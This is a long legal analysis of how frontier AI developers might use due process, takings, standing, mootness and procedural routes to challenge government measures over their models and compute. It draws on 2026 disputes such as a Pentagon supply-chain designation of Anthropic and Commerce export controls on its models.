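# Whether AI developers can use constitutional rights to resist government control of models and compute

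## What governments can do to an AI developer, and the rights it can claim

Frontier AI developers are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. In the United States the leading ones, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, belong to private owners, so a government that wants control of their models or computing capacity has to act against companies that have legal rights. A company can argue in court that no statute gives officials the power they used, that the government took its property without paying, that officials condemned it without a hearing, or that they punished it for its opinions.

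Until 2026, these arguments were discussed mostly by AI safety researchers and policy planners. In March of that year, the Department of War (the Defense Department's name since September 2025, "the Pentagon" for short) declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a finding that keeps a supplier's products out of some or all federal procurement. Anthropic sued in two courts, and by November it had won in California and lost in Washington, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an account of the litigation by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

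### What a developer has

A developer's distinctive asset is its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has the weights and knows the model's architecture can run it. Developers protect weights mainly as trade secrets, meaning information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable care to guard. They usually protect training methods and code the same way.

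AI developers rent much of their compute, the chips and data centres on which they train and run models, from cloud companies. A government can therefore cut off a developer by giving an order to its cloud provider, and the developer cannot easily claim a property right in another company's machines. *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, an essay in the foreign-policy journal Cairo Review, suggests that cloud providers may become "quasi-regulators" of AI. Its example is Amazon, which reportedly warned US officials in June 2026 that users might be able to get around the safeguards on Anthropic's model Fable 5.

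A government can occupy a building and the servers in it, but the staff's knowledge is much harder to seize because researchers can resign, and the Thirteenth Amendment forbids "involuntary servitude" except as punishment for a crime. Discussing China, where the state has far more leverage over private firms, the Cairo Review argues that a nationalised lab that loses its best researchers could fall behind even with privileged access to state compute.

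Developers also have contracts, including some with the government, which can stop buying from them. Anyone who controls enough of a developer's shares controls the company and its other assets, without having to seize its servers. The Trump administration already holds a stake in the chipmaker Intel, and in early June 2026 President Trump showed interest in public stakes in the leading AI labs.

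A government may want to use a model that it also considers dangerous. Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release because of its skill at finding software vulnerabilities, and shared it only with selected organisations responsible for critical software. By June, according to press reports, the National Security Agency was using it to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. The Cairo Review argues that a lab that withholds a model for this reason has conceded the central premise of state control, that some capabilities are too consequential for an ordinary product launch. Legally, this goes too far, because a company's admission that its product is dangerous gives no official the power to seize it. The admission does make the danger harder to dispute in court.

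### The range of measures

Seizing a company outright is, in the Cairo Review's phrase, "the outer edge of a broader continuum". In rising order of force, a government can use:

- Compelled disclosure: the company must report on its models or its compute. In 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute for steering private industry towards national defence, to make developers share safety-test results and details of large computing clusters.
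- Licensing: the company needs permission before it trains or releases a model, much as a drug maker needs approval before it sells a new medicine. OpenAI itself once argued for licences for powerful models, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank study of AI rules, recalls.
- Restriction of access: the government forbids the company to serve some or all users. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from Fable 5 and Mythos 5.
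- Blacklisting: the government marks the company as a risk and shuts it out of public contracts, as the Pentagon did to Anthropic.
- Compelled supply: the company must serve the government, on the government's terms or ahead of other customers. The usual instrument is a priority order under the Defense Production Act, which a company must fill before its other business.
- Temporary seizure: the government takes possession for a time and the owner keeps title. President Truman did this to most of the country's steel mills in 1952 to avert a strike, until the Supreme Court stopped him.
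- Permanent nationalisation: ownership or control passes to the state, through the company's assets or through its shares. In 1917 Congress authorised the wartime expropriation of ships.

Officials can use a measure for more than its stated purpose. Anthropic could not immediately tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everybody. *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, argues that the administration knew this would happen and used export controls to block the release altogether.

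The Cairo Review expects Washington to tighten control in stages, starting with reporting duties, then setting conditions on training and release, and then closely integrating the labs' work with defence and intelligence. It treats nationalisation as a last resort after a crisis, such as a Chinese breakthrough or a large training run that regulators learn about too late. Events so far fit that forecast only loosely. The administration blacklisted one developer and took its models off the market after it had dropped the Biden-era reviews, with no mandatory reporting scheme in their place.

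The amount of force a government uses is also a poor guide to how much it harms a developer. A ban on selling a new model may hurt a developer more than a month's occupation of one of its data centres, yet American law has traditionally compensated owners more readily for the occupation.

### The United States in December 2026

No federal statute requires a licence to train or release an AI model. In a June 2026 executive order, President Trump set up a voluntary 30-day process for developers to show the government their models before release. He expressly disclaimed any licensing scheme, and the legal site Just Security argues that he could not lawfully have created one without a statute. The administration has still acted repeatedly against models by name. After the order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it pressed OpenAI to offer its GPT-5.6 models first to a few organisations that the government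 had vetted, which OpenAI confirmed on June 26, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). Officials reportedly finished the details of the voluntary scheme in early August and kept them secret. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the scheme voluntary "in name only", and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, noted that outsiders could not tell which models it covered. In September the heads of the largest AI companies signed another voluntary accord with the president, as Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports. Bills in Congress would let the government block or shut down models, and Democrats take over both chambers in January, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, find it unclear what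 shape their AI legislation will take. A developer that gives way to an informal request, as OpenAI did, may have no order for a court to review if it later wants to sue.

### The two clauses

The constitutional text most useful to a developer is at the end of the Fifth Amendment. *The Constitution of the United States of America* provides there that no person shall "be deprived of life, liberty, or property, without due process of law" (the due process clause), "nor shall private property be taken for public use, without just compensation" (the takings clause).

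Procedural due process requires notice and a fair chance to respond before the government takes away liberty or property. Just compensation is the payment the government owes when it takes property, normally the fair market value. Justia's *Just Compensation* gives the courts' classic formula, "a full and perfect equivalent for the property taken". The due process and takings clauses both assume that the government will sometimes act against people and their property, and they regulate how it does so and who bears the cost.

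The Fifth Amendment's due process and takings clauses bind the federal government. The Fourteenth Amendment repeats the due process guarantee against the states but has no takings clause. The Supreme Court extended takings protection to the states in 1897, in a case over railroad land that Chicago had condemned for a street. The Federal Judicial Center's *Chicago, Burlington & Quincy Railroad Company v. Chicago* explains that the railroad won no more money, but the Court declared that a state violates due process when it takes private property for public use without just compensation. A developer can therefore raise both protections against California or New York as well as against the federal government.

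Companies can use these clauses, although the drafters did not mention companies. In an 1886 railroad case, the justices considered it so obvious that the Fourteenth Amendment covered corporations that their opinion did not discuss the question. The court reporter recorded Chief Justice Waite's remark that the Court did not wish to hear argument on it, according to an account from Stanford Law School. The point is no longer in doubt. In August 2026, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court that hears many challenges to federal agencies, addressed it in one sentence of *Hesai Technology Co. v. United States Department of Defense* (2026). The court said that corporations are persons under the due process clause, so Hesai, a lidar maker on the Pentagon's list of "Chinese military companies", could invoke it.

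The takings clause protects "private property" whoever owns it, including foreigners, and does not use the word "person". When the United States expropriated ships in the First World War, a Russian company, the Russian Volunteer Fleet, sued for payment. In 1931 the U.S. Supreme Court held that the government owes an "alien friend" the full value of what it takes. The Court ruled this way even though the United States did not recognise the Soviet government, and regardless of how that government treated American owners.

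A company also keeps its rights when it enters a regulated trade. Connecticut General, an insurer licensed to do business in California, reinsured other companies' policies on Californians. It made those contracts in Connecticut, where the premiums and any losses were payable. California taxed the premiums as part of its charge for the privilege of doing business in the state. In 1938 the U.S. Supreme Court held that tax void under the due process clause, because a state may not tax what an out-of-state company owns and does outside its borders, even if it has licensed the company to do business within them. The case was about territory, so it does not settle how much a government may demand in exchange for a licence to do something within its jurisdiction.

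### Stopping the measure, getting a hearing, getting paid

A developer can ask a court to block a measure, to make the government give the company a hearing before acting, or to make the government pay compensation. These remedies rest on different rights, and winning one does not entitle the developer to the others.

Suppose the Commerce Department orders a developer to hand over a copy of its newest model's weights for military use, without giving reasons or offering money. If no statute gives the department this power, the developer can ask a court to stop the order. Offering payment would not make the order lawful, because the power to take property "is seated in Congress, not the executive", in the words of the Heritage Foundation's guide to the Constitution. If Congress has passed such a statute, the developer can still object that nobody showed it the evidence or let it reply. A court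 that agrees will require a hearing, after which the department may issue the same order again. If the statute is valid and the hearing fair, the military gets the weights, and the developer can only sue for their value.

In real cases too, a successful legal challenge may not undo the government's action. Hesai won its appeal because the judges held that the Pentagon should have shown the company the unclassified evidence and let it respond before listing it. But they left the listing in force while the Pentagon did so. The ruling came 22 months after the disputed listing, and by then the Pentagon had already put Hesai on a new list. Under the 1917 ship statute, an owner who thought the government's price too low could accept 75 per cent of it and sue for more, but the government kept the ship.

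The boundaries are not exact. In the California insurance case, the court struck down a tax outright under the due process clause. A company can also use the First Amendment to stop a punishment if it proves that officials imposed it because of the company's speech, even where a statute would otherwise permit the punishment.

A developer that wants to stop a government measure usually asks for an injunction, a court order that forbids or requires an action. A preliminary injunction blocks the measure while the case goes on. For an AI developer, this may matter more than the final judgment, since a model can be out of date long before an appeal is over.

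Any such order is harder to get in national security cases, because courts defer to the executive on that subject. Judges accept officials' findings and predictions if they are reasonable and have some support, even if the judges would have reached a different conclusion. In September 2026, two of three D.C. Circuit judges upheld the Pentagon's finding that Anthropic's software was "subject to manipulation" by its maker. By then the government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government's version of the model after deployment, but the majority thought it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates.

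Courts defer less to the government on national security when the dispute is about procedure. In Hesai's case, the Pentagon argued that advance warning might let companies hide their ties to foreign governments, for instance by moving assets into new entities. The judges wanted a specific reason to fear this from Hesai, a publicly traded company that already knew the Pentagon was watching it, and found none. A claim for payment challenges the government's security judgment least, because the owner can accept that the government needed the property and argue only about what it owes.

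It is still unclear how far courts will defer to the executive in AI cases. Anthropic has asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, and on November 18 the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

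## Who may sue, when, and in which court

A federal court will not consider any of these rights until the plaintiff shows standing, the right to have a court hear a claim. The Constitution lets federal judges decide only "Cases" and "Controversies", which the Supreme Court reads to exclude suits by people who object to a government decision but are not harmed by it.

### The company a measure targets

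The Supreme Court set out the modern test for standing in Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife (1992). Environmental groups had challenged a rule that freed federal agencies from consulting wildlife officials about projects abroad. Two of the groups' members swore that they had visited the habitats of endangered animals in Egypt and Sri Lanka and meant to go back some day. The groups lost because the Court held that these plans were too vague to show an injury.

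Under Lujan, a plaintiff needs an injury that is concrete, personal to the plaintiff, and either present or imminent. The defendant's conduct must have caused the injury, and a court order must be likely to remedy it. Justice Scalia wrote that when the government regulates the plaintiff, there is ordinarily "little question" about these requirements. When it regulates someone else, the plaintiff's injury depends on how that party reacts, and standing becomes "substantially more difficult" to prove.

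The order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June 2026 illustrates both situations. It was an is-informed letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell one company that it now needs an export licence for a stated item or transaction. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent it to Anthropic on June 12 and threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and that the company complied the same day.

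Anthropic plainly had standing to challenge the letter. The letter made it lose the use of a product it had sold to a very large public, and an order setting the letter aside would have let it switch the models back on. But Anthropic did not sue. It objected publicly, sent technical staff to meet Commerce officials on June 15, and got the restrictions lifted by the end of the month. It had reasons to negotiate, since it was already in litigation with the same government in two courts and had filed confidentially for a stock-market listing a few weeks earlier. Anyone else who wanted a judge to rule on the letter had to show an injury of their own.

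### Customers and cloud companies

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose customer that builds drafting and case-management tools for lawyers, sued the government in federal court in Washington on June 23. It asked the judge to set the directive aside and said it would seek a preliminary order blocking enforcement, according to CNA's *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access*. Lutnick was among the defendants, and Anthropic was not a party.

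MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Legion claimed a "contractual right and license" to use Fable 5, which it called integral to building and running its platform. Legion also argued that the directive went beyond what Congress allows under the Export Control Reform Act, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (a 1977 statute on economic measures in a national emergency), and the Administrative Procedure Act (the general statute on how federal agencies make decisions). It called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" because competitors would gain ground that it could never recover. A plaintiff must show irreparable harm to get a preliminary injunction.

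Legion had a good case for standing. Its developers included Canadians working from Canada, and the letter left Anthropic no lawful way to serve them without a licence, so their loss of access did not depend on Anthropic's choices. The case was weaker for Legion's American staff. Lutnick had not forbidden Anthropic to serve them, and they lost access only because Anthropic cut off all its customers. Still, the Supreme Court has accepted injuries caused through a third party's reaction when that reaction is predictable. In Department of Commerce v. New York (2019), it let states challenge a citizenship question on the census because the question would predictably lead some households not to reply. In Diamond Alternative Energy v. EPA (2025), it let fuel producers challenge the federal approval of California rules that pushed carmakers towards electric vehicles, because such rules reduce fuel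 sales. An American customer with only American staff could have relied on the same reasoning against the June letter, and Anthropic's statement that it was working to restore access would have helped to show that a court order would bring it back.

The contract added little to Legion's standing, because losing a tool that a business depends on is an injury even if the business had no legal right to keep it. A contractual right matters more to a customer that seeks payment or a hearing, because those claims require property or some other legal interest.

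A customer that sues under a statute must also show that its interests at least arguably fall within the "zone of interests" that Congress meant the statute to protect or regulate. Courts apply this test leniently. To meet it, an American customer could cite the Export Control Reform Act's requirement that officials consider the effect of controls on the American economy.

No judge ruled on these questions in Legion's case. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reported that the government had "yet to respond" the day after the filing, and federal rules give it 60 days to answer a complaint. On July 7, Sawicki's *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (2026) reported that Legion had dropped its claims about two weeks after filing. The government had withdrawn the directive by then. Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's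 lawyers, said the dispute was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process", according to her firm Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

Cloud companies could have made a similar argument about lost sales. Amazon, Google and Microsoft resell Anthropic's models, and after the government lifted the controls Anthropic still had to bring Fable 5 back to their platforms, according to IBTimes UK's *Howard Lutnick Reverses Export Freeze That Locked Foreign Users Out*. A cloud company might also claim that the government had regulated it directly. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the June measures as the first export controls on both AI models and the provision of access to them, and finds that they raise uncertainty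 for the cloud industry. A cloud company that reasonably feared penalties for serving a foreign user would have an injury that did not depend on Anthropic. But Lutnick had addressed the letter to Anthropic, so the cloud company would first have to show that the restriction applied to its own conduct.

### Foreign-national employees

The June letter also barred Anthropic from giving the two models to its own foreign-national staff, including those in the United States. An engineer on a work visa in San Francisco who lost her job because she could no longer use the model would have standing. Standing would be harder to show if she had stayed on full pay and worked on something else for two weeks. She could point to interrupted research or a damaged career, but a court might find either injury too slight or too speculative. The company could more easily sue over the labour it lost.

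An employee in the United States can invoke the Constitution, because the due process clause protects every "person" in the country, whatever their citizenship. The employee might still lose. In Mathews v. Diaz (1976), the Supreme Court let the federal government treat noncitizens differently from citizens in a medical insurance scheme, and required very little justification. The employees' dispute over Mythos 5 was also brief. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that on June 26 Lutnick let Anthropic's foreign-national employees use the model again but kept the restrictions on Fable 5.

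### Shareholders

If a government order harms a developer and its shares lose value as a result, the claim normally belongs to the company and not to its investors, even if they lose a great deal. Starr International v. United States applied this rule broadly.

In September 2008 the Federal Reserve rescued the insurer AIG with a loan of up to $85 billion and demanded 79.9 per cent of the company's equity. Starr International, a large AIG shareholder, sued for payment in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears money claims against the United States. AIG's board declined to join the suit. In 2015 the trial judge found that the Federal Reserve had no legal authority to take the equity, but awarded Starr nothing because AIG would have gone bankrupt without the loan, leaving its shares worthless. In 2017 the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for these claims, threw out the finding of illegality.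 It held that any overpayment in shares came from AIG, so only AIG could sue over it. The court reasoned the same way in 2022 about shareholders of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the mortgage companies whose profits the Treasury had been collecting.

The same rule would have applied to an Anthropic investor in June 2026. Anthropic's latest valuation was above $900 billion, so even a small percentage fall would have cost its investors billions of dollars, but the lost sales were the company's. A shareholder can ask the directors to sue and, if they refuse, can sometimes sue on the company's behalf. Courts usually respect a refusal made in good faith and on proper information, and a board that preferred to negotiate with the Commerce Department could easily have justified refusing.

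The rule matters most if the government wants a stake in a developer. If the company issues new shares to the Treasury under pressure, each existing shareholder ends up with a smaller part of the company, which is close to what happened to AIG's owners. If management agrees to the deal, the one party that could challenge it in court has consented, and the other shareholders have to sue the directors under state company law for breaching their duties. If officials instead confiscate shares, each holder loses their own property and can sue directly. A government that wants control and expects lawsuits therefore has a strong reason to choose new shares.

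### Foreign companies

A foreign company's constitutional rights depend largely on its connection with the United States. In 2013 the Supreme Court held that Congress could not require American organisations to adopt a policy opposing prostitution as a condition of receiving federal money to fight HIV abroad, because this compelled them to speak. The organisations then asked for the same protection for their foreign affiliates. In Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society (2020), the Court refused, by five votes to three. It held that foreigners outside American territory have no rights under the Constitution, and that a legally separate foreign affiliate cannot claim the rights of its American partner.

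A European bank that lost access to Fable 5 in June and did no business in the United States therefore had no First or Fifth Amendment claim. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that was testing the models when it lost access, had even less chance, because the D.C. Circuit does not count foreign states as "persons" under the due process clause. If an American developer operates through a separate company abroad, the ruling may also leave that company without a free-speech claim.

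Foreign companies with a presence in the United States have a stronger claim to due process. Hesai, the Chinese lidar maker, sued together with its subsidiary. In *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* (2026), Judge Garcia treated the two as one party and applied the due process clause without discussing nationality. He relied on earlier D.C. Circuit cases about groups that the State Department had listed as terrorist organisations. In one of them, from 2001, an Iranian opposition group could claim due process because it had a presence in Washington. A foreign AI developer with an American office, staff and customers has a reasonable argument that the clause protects it too, although the D.C. Circuit has not said how small a presence would be enough.

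### Threats, pressure and suing early

A developer that waits for an order before suing may lose its best product for weeks, but if it sues earlier, the government will argue that nothing has happened to it yet. Courts treat this objection as a question of either standing, which requires an imminent injury, or ripeness, which requires a dispute definite enough for a judge to decide.

The leading case on suing before a law is enforced is Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus (2014). An anti-abortion group wanted to put up a billboard accusing an Ohio congressman of voting for taxpayer-funded abortion. He complained to the state's elections commission under a law against false campaign statements. He dropped the complaint after losing his seat, but the group wanted to say similar things in later elections. The Supreme Court unanimously let the group's challenge to the law go ahead. A plaintiff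 may sue this early if it intends to do something that the Constitution arguably protects, the law arguably forbids it, and there is a credible threat of enforcement.

If Congress made it a crime to publish model weights without a licence, a developer that planned to publish could sue before the law was enforced against it, since publication is arguably speech. For conduct that is less clearly speech, a developer could rely on Abbott Laboratories v. Gardner (1967), in which drug makers challenged a labelling rule before anyone had enforced it against them. They had to reprint their labels at great expense or risk prosecution, and the Court thought this choice was enough hardship. A developer that had to halt a costly training run or risk a penalty would be in much the same position.

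A general fear of government action does not give a developer standing to sue. In Clapper v. Amnesty International (2013), lawyers and journalists believed that the government would intercept their calls with foreign contacts, and some had spent money to avoid it. The Court found the interception too speculative and held that people cannot create standing by spending money on precautions against a harm that may never come. A developer that builds a backup data centre because it fears nationalisation would likewise not gain standing by doing so.

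Arthur Rothrock, Legion's chief executive, asked who was to say that the government could not do this to "another company, like OpenAI", according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*. OpenAI could not have sued over Anthropic's letter merely because it might be next, but that can change if the government repeatedly acts against similar targets. The American Bar Association sued over what it described as a policy of punishing law firms whose work President Trump disliked. *American Bar Association v. Executive Office of the President*, a running case summary by Petrillo, Vandergriff and Ligon (2025), reports that in March 2026 Judge Amir Ali rejected the government's arguments that the association lacked standing and had sued too early. He found that it had gone well beyond a vague complaint about policy by describing specific, coordinated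 actions with "materially identical" sanctions. An association may sue for its members if one of them could have sued and the subject fits its purpose, so AI companies that are nervous about appearing as plaintiffs could sue through a trade body.

Informal pressure is harder to challenge in court, but the Supreme Court unanimously let one such claim proceed in National Rifle Association v. Vullo (2024). The gun group alleged that New York's insurance regulator had met executives of Lloyd's, the insurance market, and offered to go easy on unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped doing business with gun groups. The Court held that officials may try to persuade private companies but may not coerce them into punishing someone else's speech. The justices distinguished persuasion from coercion by considering the official's tone and regulatory power, whether the listener heard a threat, and whether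 the official mentioned consequences.

In Murthy v. Missouri, two states and five social-media users complained that federal officials had pressed platforms to remove posts about Covid-19 and elections. The Court held, six to three, that they had no standing. The platforms had their own reasons for moderating posts and had started doing so before the officials contacted them. The plaintiffs could not trace a particular removal to a particular official, or show that such a removal was likely to happen to them again.

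If officials warned Amazon to stop hosting a developer whose opinions they disliked, the developer's position would resemble the gun group's, and Vullo would support its claim. OpenAI's customers who had to wait for GPT-5.6 in June 2026 would look more like the users in Murthy, because OpenAI might have had its own reasons for a slow release. OpenAI falls between the two. It agreed to the government's request, which makes coercion harder to prove, but the request came two weeks after the Commerce Department had taken a rival's best models off the market. A judge applying Vullo could reasonably ask whether OpenAI understood the request as a threat. Axios reported that OpenAI said the reviews were not sustainable.

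The gun group eventually lost its claim for damages because an appeals court held in 2025 that the regulator had qualified immunity, which protects officials unless they broke clearly established law. Damages are rarely available at all against federal officials. That leaves an injunction, which requires the plaintiff to show that the pressure is likely to continue.

### When the government withdraws the measure

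The government can also end a lawsuit by granting what the plaintiff wants. A case becomes moot when no court order could make a practical difference, and a federal court can no longer decide it. Officials who expect to lose can therefore withdraw a measure before judgment and keep the power to impose it again.

The Supreme Court makes it difficult for a defendant to end a case by voluntarily stopping the challenged conduct. In FBI v. Fikre (2024), an American citizen said that agents had put him on the No Fly List and offered to remove him if he became an informant. After he sued, the government took him off the list and declared that it would not put him back "based on the currently available information". The justices unanimously held that the case could continue. The government had to show that the conduct could not reasonably be expected to recur, but its promise covered only current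 information and left it free to put him back on the list later for the same reasons.

The D.C. Circuit dealt with a related problem in August 2026. The Pentagon publishes its list of Chinese military companies every year, so a company that challenges one year's listing may find a new one in force before the judges rule. This happened to the drone maker DJI in June 2026, after its appeal hearing. Judge Garcia (2026), in *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense*, wrote for the panel that DJI's case was not moot, because each annual listing might do its own damage to DJI's reputation and the Pentagon might well list the company again with the same explanations or the same lack of notice. Four days later, in Hesai's case, Garcia added that the failure to give notice might already have happened again. The rulings are narrow because the Pentagon had not argued mootness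 in either appeal, and so had not tried to carry its burden of proving it. In DJI's case, the panel left open whether the parties could prove mootness later.

In Hesai's appeal, the Pentagon argued that the case was unripe because the company had not named a contract, grant or loan that it wanted and could not get. The judges disagreed because losing the right to compete for government contracts was an injury, and it had already happened. A blacklisted AI developer can therefore sue without waiting to lose a particular bid. But the judges noted that Hesai had not given up its interest in such work, and they did not decide the question for a company that had.

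Export controls have led to disputes over whether a case is moot. Defense Distributed, a company that publishes files for 3-D-printing guns, fought the State Department for years over arms-export rules. In May 2021 it asked a Texas judge for a preliminary injunction. Before he could rule, the government filed a notice that the case was moot because the department no longer regulated such files (*Defense Distributed v. United States Department of State*, US District Court for the Western District of Texas, 2023).

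The June 12 letter's controls on Anthropic lasted 18 days. On June 30 Lutnick announced that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The withdrawal was conditional. The reporters Frenkel and Swanson wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models, work with the government on standards for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to "reevaluate" if the company broke these commitments.

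Legion could have cited that reservation to keep its case alive. Under Fikre, an official who openly reserves the option of repeating a measure has not shown that it will not recur. Courts can also hear a dispute that ends too quickly to litigate if it is likely to arise again between the same parties, and 18 days is certainly too short. But whether the controls came back depended on Anthropic's behaviour and the Commerce Department's judgment, and Legion would have had to persuade a judge that it was likely to lose access again. Anthropic would have had a stronger argument because it was still subject to the conditions. A claim for money avoids the problem because withdrawing an order does not repay past losses.

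### Routes to court

The choice of court depends on the statute that officials used and on what the developer wants.

| Route | Where | What a developer can win | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrative Procedure Act | Federal district court | An order setting the measure aside, or an injunction | No damages; the agency's action must be final; Congress has exempted export controls |
| Supply-chain petition | D.C. Circuit, with no trial court first | An order holding the exclusion unlawful | 60 days to file |
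| Constitutional claim, or claim that officials plainly exceeded their powers | Federal district court | An injunction or a declaration | Judges rarely accept the claim about excess of power |
| Tucker Act | Court of Federal Claims | Money | Six years to file; almost no power to stop a measure |

Developers would ordinarily sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a person harmed by a federal agency ask a district court to set aside action that is unlawful, unreasonable or badly explained. The judge reviews the record the agency had when it acted, so officials cannot easily invent better reasons afterwards. The president is not an agency under the statute, so plaintiffs instead sue the officials who carry out presidential orders.

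Anthropic filed a five-count complaint in the US District Court for the Northern District of California on March 9, 2026 (Beck, 2026, *Anthropic Sues Defense Department Over Supply Chain Risk Designation*). It challenged the supply-chain designation, the order that all federal agencies stop using its products, and the ban on defence contractors doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. The court called the record "slim" when the government finally submitted the documents behind these decisions (*Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*, 2026).

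Anthropic had to file a second case in Washington because the Pentagon had also relied on a different statute. Under a 2018 law on supply-chain security in federal procurement, a company that an agency excludes must take its challenge straight to the D.C. Circuit. Three appeal judges decide the case on the agency's file, with no trial judge to hear witnesses or order the government to produce more evidence. Anthropic asked them to suspend the designation while they considered the case, saying it could lose billions of dollars in revenue. The judges refused, weighing "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the Pentagon's need to obtain AI during a military conflict, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*. In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic argues that the later ruling against it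 exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

Export controls are much harder to challenge in court. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which Just Security considers the most likely basis for the June letter, exempts the Commerce Department's actions under it from judicial review under the Administrative Procedure Act. Legion's claim under the Administrative Procedure Act would therefore probably have failed. Its argument that the department had exceeded its powers could have survived, but only as a type of claim that plaintiffs seldom win. In a 2025 case about nuclear waste, the Supreme Court compared such claims to a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw in American football. Esquel, a textile group, brought one after Commerce restricted exports to one of its Chinese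 companies over alleged forced labour. In 2022 the D.C. Circuit refused it a preliminary injunction, explaining that officials must have plainly exceeded their powers and violated a clear and mandatory prohibition.

Oddly, courts fully review the Pentagon's reasons for barring a company from government contracts, but barely review Commerce's reasons for stopping a company from selling a model to anyone abroad. An administration that can choose between the two has an incentive to use export controls.

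Constitutional claims are the main exception to these bars. In Webster v. Doe (1988), the Central Intelligence Agency had dismissed an employee who told it that he was gay. A statute allowed the director to dismiss any employee whenever he thought it advisable in the national interest. The Supreme Court held that judges could not review the dismissal under the Administrative Procedure Act, because the statute gave them no standard to apply, but could still hear the employee's claim that it violated the Constitution. The Court also held that Congress must say so clearly if it wants to bar constitutional claims, because leaving no court to hear them would itself raise a serious constitutional question.

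The export statute contains no such clear language. Anthropic could therefore have gone to a district court in June and argued that the letter punished its speech or denied it due process, though it could not have asked the judge to weigh Lutnick's reasons in the ordinary way. MLex reported only statutory claims in Legion's complaint, and the exemption would have affected those most. A foreign customer with no constitutional rights would have had almost no claims left. Anthropic could also have disobeyed the letter and raised its objections when the government tried to punish it, but few companies would risk prosecution to get a hearing.

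A developer seeking money from the federal government sues in the Court of Federal Claims under the Tucker Act, an 1887 statute that lets people sue the United States on contracts and for payments that the Constitution or another law requires. The government often tries to move other disputes there too. In April 2025 the Supreme Court allowed the administration to withhold teacher-training grants while a lawsuit continued, because the states seeking the money had probably brought a contract claim in the wrong court. A developer that loses a Pentagon contract can expect the same argument if it asks a district judge to restore the contract.

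The Court of Federal Claims cannot hear a claim while the same plaintiff has a suit pending elsewhere on substantially the same facts, even if the two suits seek different remedies. The Supreme Court applied this rule strictly in United States v. Tohono O'odham Nation (2011). Because its California case is still open, Anthropic could not now file a claim in the Court of Federal Claims for compensation over the same designation. It could wait for the California case to end, but the six-year limit on filing would keep running and could expire during a long fight over an injunction.

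### Secret evidence

In national security cases, Congress sometimes lets judges privately read evidence that the government withholds from the other side. The law behind the list of Chinese military companies has allowed this since 2024, and DJI's case shows that judges may have to do it. The Pentagon had blacked out its entire explanation of how DJI contributes to China's defence industry. The trial judge upheld that finding using only the unclassified papers, without reading the full report. The appeals panel, in an opinion by Judge Garcia, disagreed on this point and sent the case back.

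The state secrets privilege is more drastic because it removes evidence from the case. In United States v. Reynolds (1953), the widows of three civilians killed in a military plane crash sought the accident report, and the Supreme Court let the Air Force withhold it. Sometimes a case cannot continue because, without the secret, the plaintiff cannot prove its claim or the government cannot defend itself. Courts will not hear a suit over a contract whose existence is secret, a rule that dates to an 1876 decision about a Civil War spy.

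Companies with classified contracts have lost large claims under this rule. In 1991 the Navy cancelled a stealth aircraft project for default and demanded more than a billion dollars back from its contractors, General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas. The companies said the government had caused the delays by withholding what it knew about stealth technology, and claimed more than a billion dollars themselves. In 2011 the Supreme Court found that this defence could not be tested without revealing military secrets, and left both sides with whatever they held when the lawsuit began. A developer whose model the government runs on classified networks could face the same obstacle if it had to prove how much the government used the model, or for what. It might then be unable to collect even on a contract that the government admits it signed.

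## Whether a statute authorises the measure

Once a developer is in the right court, the judges will usually ask first which law gave officials the power to act. Federal courts avoid constitutional rulings when they can decide a case on a statute. A developer that wins because no law authorised the measure stops the measure itself.

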